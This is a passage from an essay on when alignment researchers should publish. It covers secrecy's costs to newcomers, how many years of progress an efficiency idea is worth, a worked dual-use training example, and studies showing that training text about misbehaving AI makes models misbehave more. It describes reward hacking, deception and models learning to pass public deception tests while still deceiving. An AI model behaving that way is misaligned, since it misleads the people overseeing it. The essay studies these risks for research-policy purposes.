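People who imagine alignment as a single brilliant insight can easily miss some drawbacks of secrecy. One commenter quoted a writer who compared interpretability tools to cars and programming libraries, which improved because thousands of people used them, complained and made small changes. The writer would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let everyone look inside their models.

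Newcomers lose the most when research circulates privately because, as Hobbhahn and Chan note, the trusted circle usually leaves out people without connections. If they don't publish, they also give up the most obvious way to get noticed and hired. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, worried that talk of hazards was paralysing newcomers. He wrote that beginners working alone are unlikely to produce good research on their first project, let alone advance capabilities by accident.

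Nanda also thought that choosing what to study matters more than deciding what to publish. Most research that would do direct harm if published is probably not worth doing. The researcher Stephen Casper made much the same point. Choosing carefully what to study is the one safeguard that works equally well in an open community, although it doesn't help someone who has already made an unexpected discovery.

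Hobbhahn and Chan recommend deciding case by case how widely to share work. High-risk work should go first to a few trusted people, and the rest can go to an alignment forum, a preprint site or a conference, in order of increasing audience. They consider the risk highest for basic insights into how networks learn, lower for methods of detecting what a model knows, and lowest for further examples of a known finding.

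### How much one idea is worth

How careful researchers need to be depends partly on how much of the progress in AI comes from ideas. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main cause of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

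Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that developers need about six times less computing each year to train a model of the same capability. That makes it possible to express the value of an idea in time. An idea that reduces the cost of training by a fraction s makes training 1/(1 − s) times as efficient, and the field improves by a factor of 6^t in t years. The idea is therefore worth

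t = ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln 6 years of progress.

| Saving in training cost | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10 days |
| 10% | 3 weeks |
| 50% | nearly 5 months |
| 90% | 15 months |

These figures assume that every developer adopts the idea at once and that nobody would otherwise have found it. If somebody else would have published it six months later, the developers are ahead only for those six months. Early access may let them make further discoveries sooner, but most small savings still don't matter much.

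It is hard to know how much an idea improves efficiency, however, because the gain can depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The transformer was six times as efficient as the design it replaced at about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. The researchers estimated that it was about 91 times as efficient at the scale its inventors used when they introduced it in 2017. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that such ideas may have little benefit in a small test, or even make things worse, so a volunteer with one graphics card could easily overlook an important one.

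Ideas about a model's design may also matter less than better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the published training recipes of 2019 to 2025 with the public datasets of the same years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, they used at most 10^19 operations, so they may have underestimated the benefit of recipes that work best at a large scale.

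An idea also has little value until somebody tests it. Kaplan described computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments. Tripling both triples progress, but tripling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.8. A company with hundreds of untested ideas therefore gains little from one more. It gains much more from an idea with convincing test results, because it can skip some of the experiments.

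AI companies treat such ideas as valuable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic made METR remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A volunteer's idea may therefore already be known at the leading companies, and publishing it might mainly help their competitors catch up, but the volunteer has no way to find out.

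AI research agents probably make rediscovery quicker. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If other researchers would once have taken a year on average to find an idea, the rediscovery model used earlier for software flaws gives a 39% chance that somebody finds it within six months. If they now work twice as fast, the chance is 63%.

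That is only a rough guide, because faster progress on capabilities doesn't necessarily mean that people find each idea twice as fast. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, while Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for extra computing power. The cause hardly matters to a volunteer keeping a secret, because more computing power also lets other people test ideas sooner.

Rediscovery matters less here than it does for a software flaw, because a company that finds the same training method will probably keep it to itself. Even if several companies discover it independently, a volunteer who stays silent might still slow down the rest.

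### A finding with two uses

Suppose a volunteer in an open project finds that some parts of a small language model settle into their final roles early in training. Alignment researchers could use this to check those parts for unwanted behaviour before training ends. But it also suggests that a developer could spend less on training by no longer adjusting the parts once they have settled. In a quick test, the volunteer saves 10% this way.

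Taken at face value, the saving is worth at most three weeks of progress. It might disappear or grow in a large model, and one small test can't show which. Large developers watch their own training closely, so they are likely to notice the same pattern if they haven't already.

The volunteer has produced an observation about how the model learns and a tested way to save money. Publishing only the observation would keep nearly all of the alignment benefit, because the test mostly helps people who train models by saving them from running it themselves. A clever reader might still guess that the parts no longer need adjusting, but this idea hazard seems acceptable for a saving of this size.

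The volunteer needs to consult someone before posting the charts in a public channel, where somebody will probably ask whether the trick makes training cheaper. At Conjecture, the volunteer would speak privately to the project leader or the coordinator, who could turn the cost experiment into a separate secret project. Many open projects have no coordinator, but Hobbhahn and Chan suggest asking a more experienced researcher.

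If the test had saved 90%, the observation alone could have been worth more than a year of progress to anyone who guessed what it implied. The volunteer would have good reason to keep both results within a very small group and look for an alignment benefit large enough to justify releasing either. Even so, faster research elsewhere might soon make their silence pointless.

### When models read about misbehaviour

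Alignment researchers also have to consider that their writing may become training data for AI models. Developers train models on text from the web, which includes long discussions of how AI systems might deceive people or escape human control.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes models behave worse. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying how much of the text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding invented documents about misbehaving AI made the models noticeably more likely to misbehave. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them.

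Researchers at Anthropic had earlier found something similar with reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success instead of doing the task properly. They trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often does this. The documents gave no instructions, but the largest model's rate of reward hacking roughly doubled. Documents claiming that Claude never does it had the opposite effect.

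This took a lot of text. Most of the change appeared within the first 59 million tokens, or about 44 million words, the length of several hundred books. A small group of volunteers won't write that much about one danger. In Anthropic's experiment, standard training afterwards also cancelled the increase, which is more encouraging than what Tice and colleagues found. Neither experiment shows the effect of a few forum posts among trillions of words of other text, but it is probably very small.

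One proposed remedy is to discuss dangers only in private. That would exclude independent researchers from the problems that most need attention, so its supporters would limit it to dangers that are new, hard to think of or especially catastrophic. Another is to show forum posts only to logged-in users, which would block some of the programs that collect training data while still letting people read the posts. Developers could also filter such discussions out of their training data. Hobbhahn and Chan warned that no filter would be perfect, and that future models would be able to browse the web anyway.

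Adding good examples looks more promising than hiding bad ones. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment from the start of training, and have published their models and data so that others can build on the work. Adding good examples lets researchers continue their discussions in public, but it works only if developers do it.

Publishing tests for misbehaviour carries a more definite risk. If developers train a model on a public test for deception, it may learn to pass that test and still deceive people in ways the test doesn't cover. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore want researchers to keep some tests private, much as Gray Swan withheld part of its collection of attacks. An open project that writes its tests in a public repository can do this only if a few members agree to write some elsewhere.
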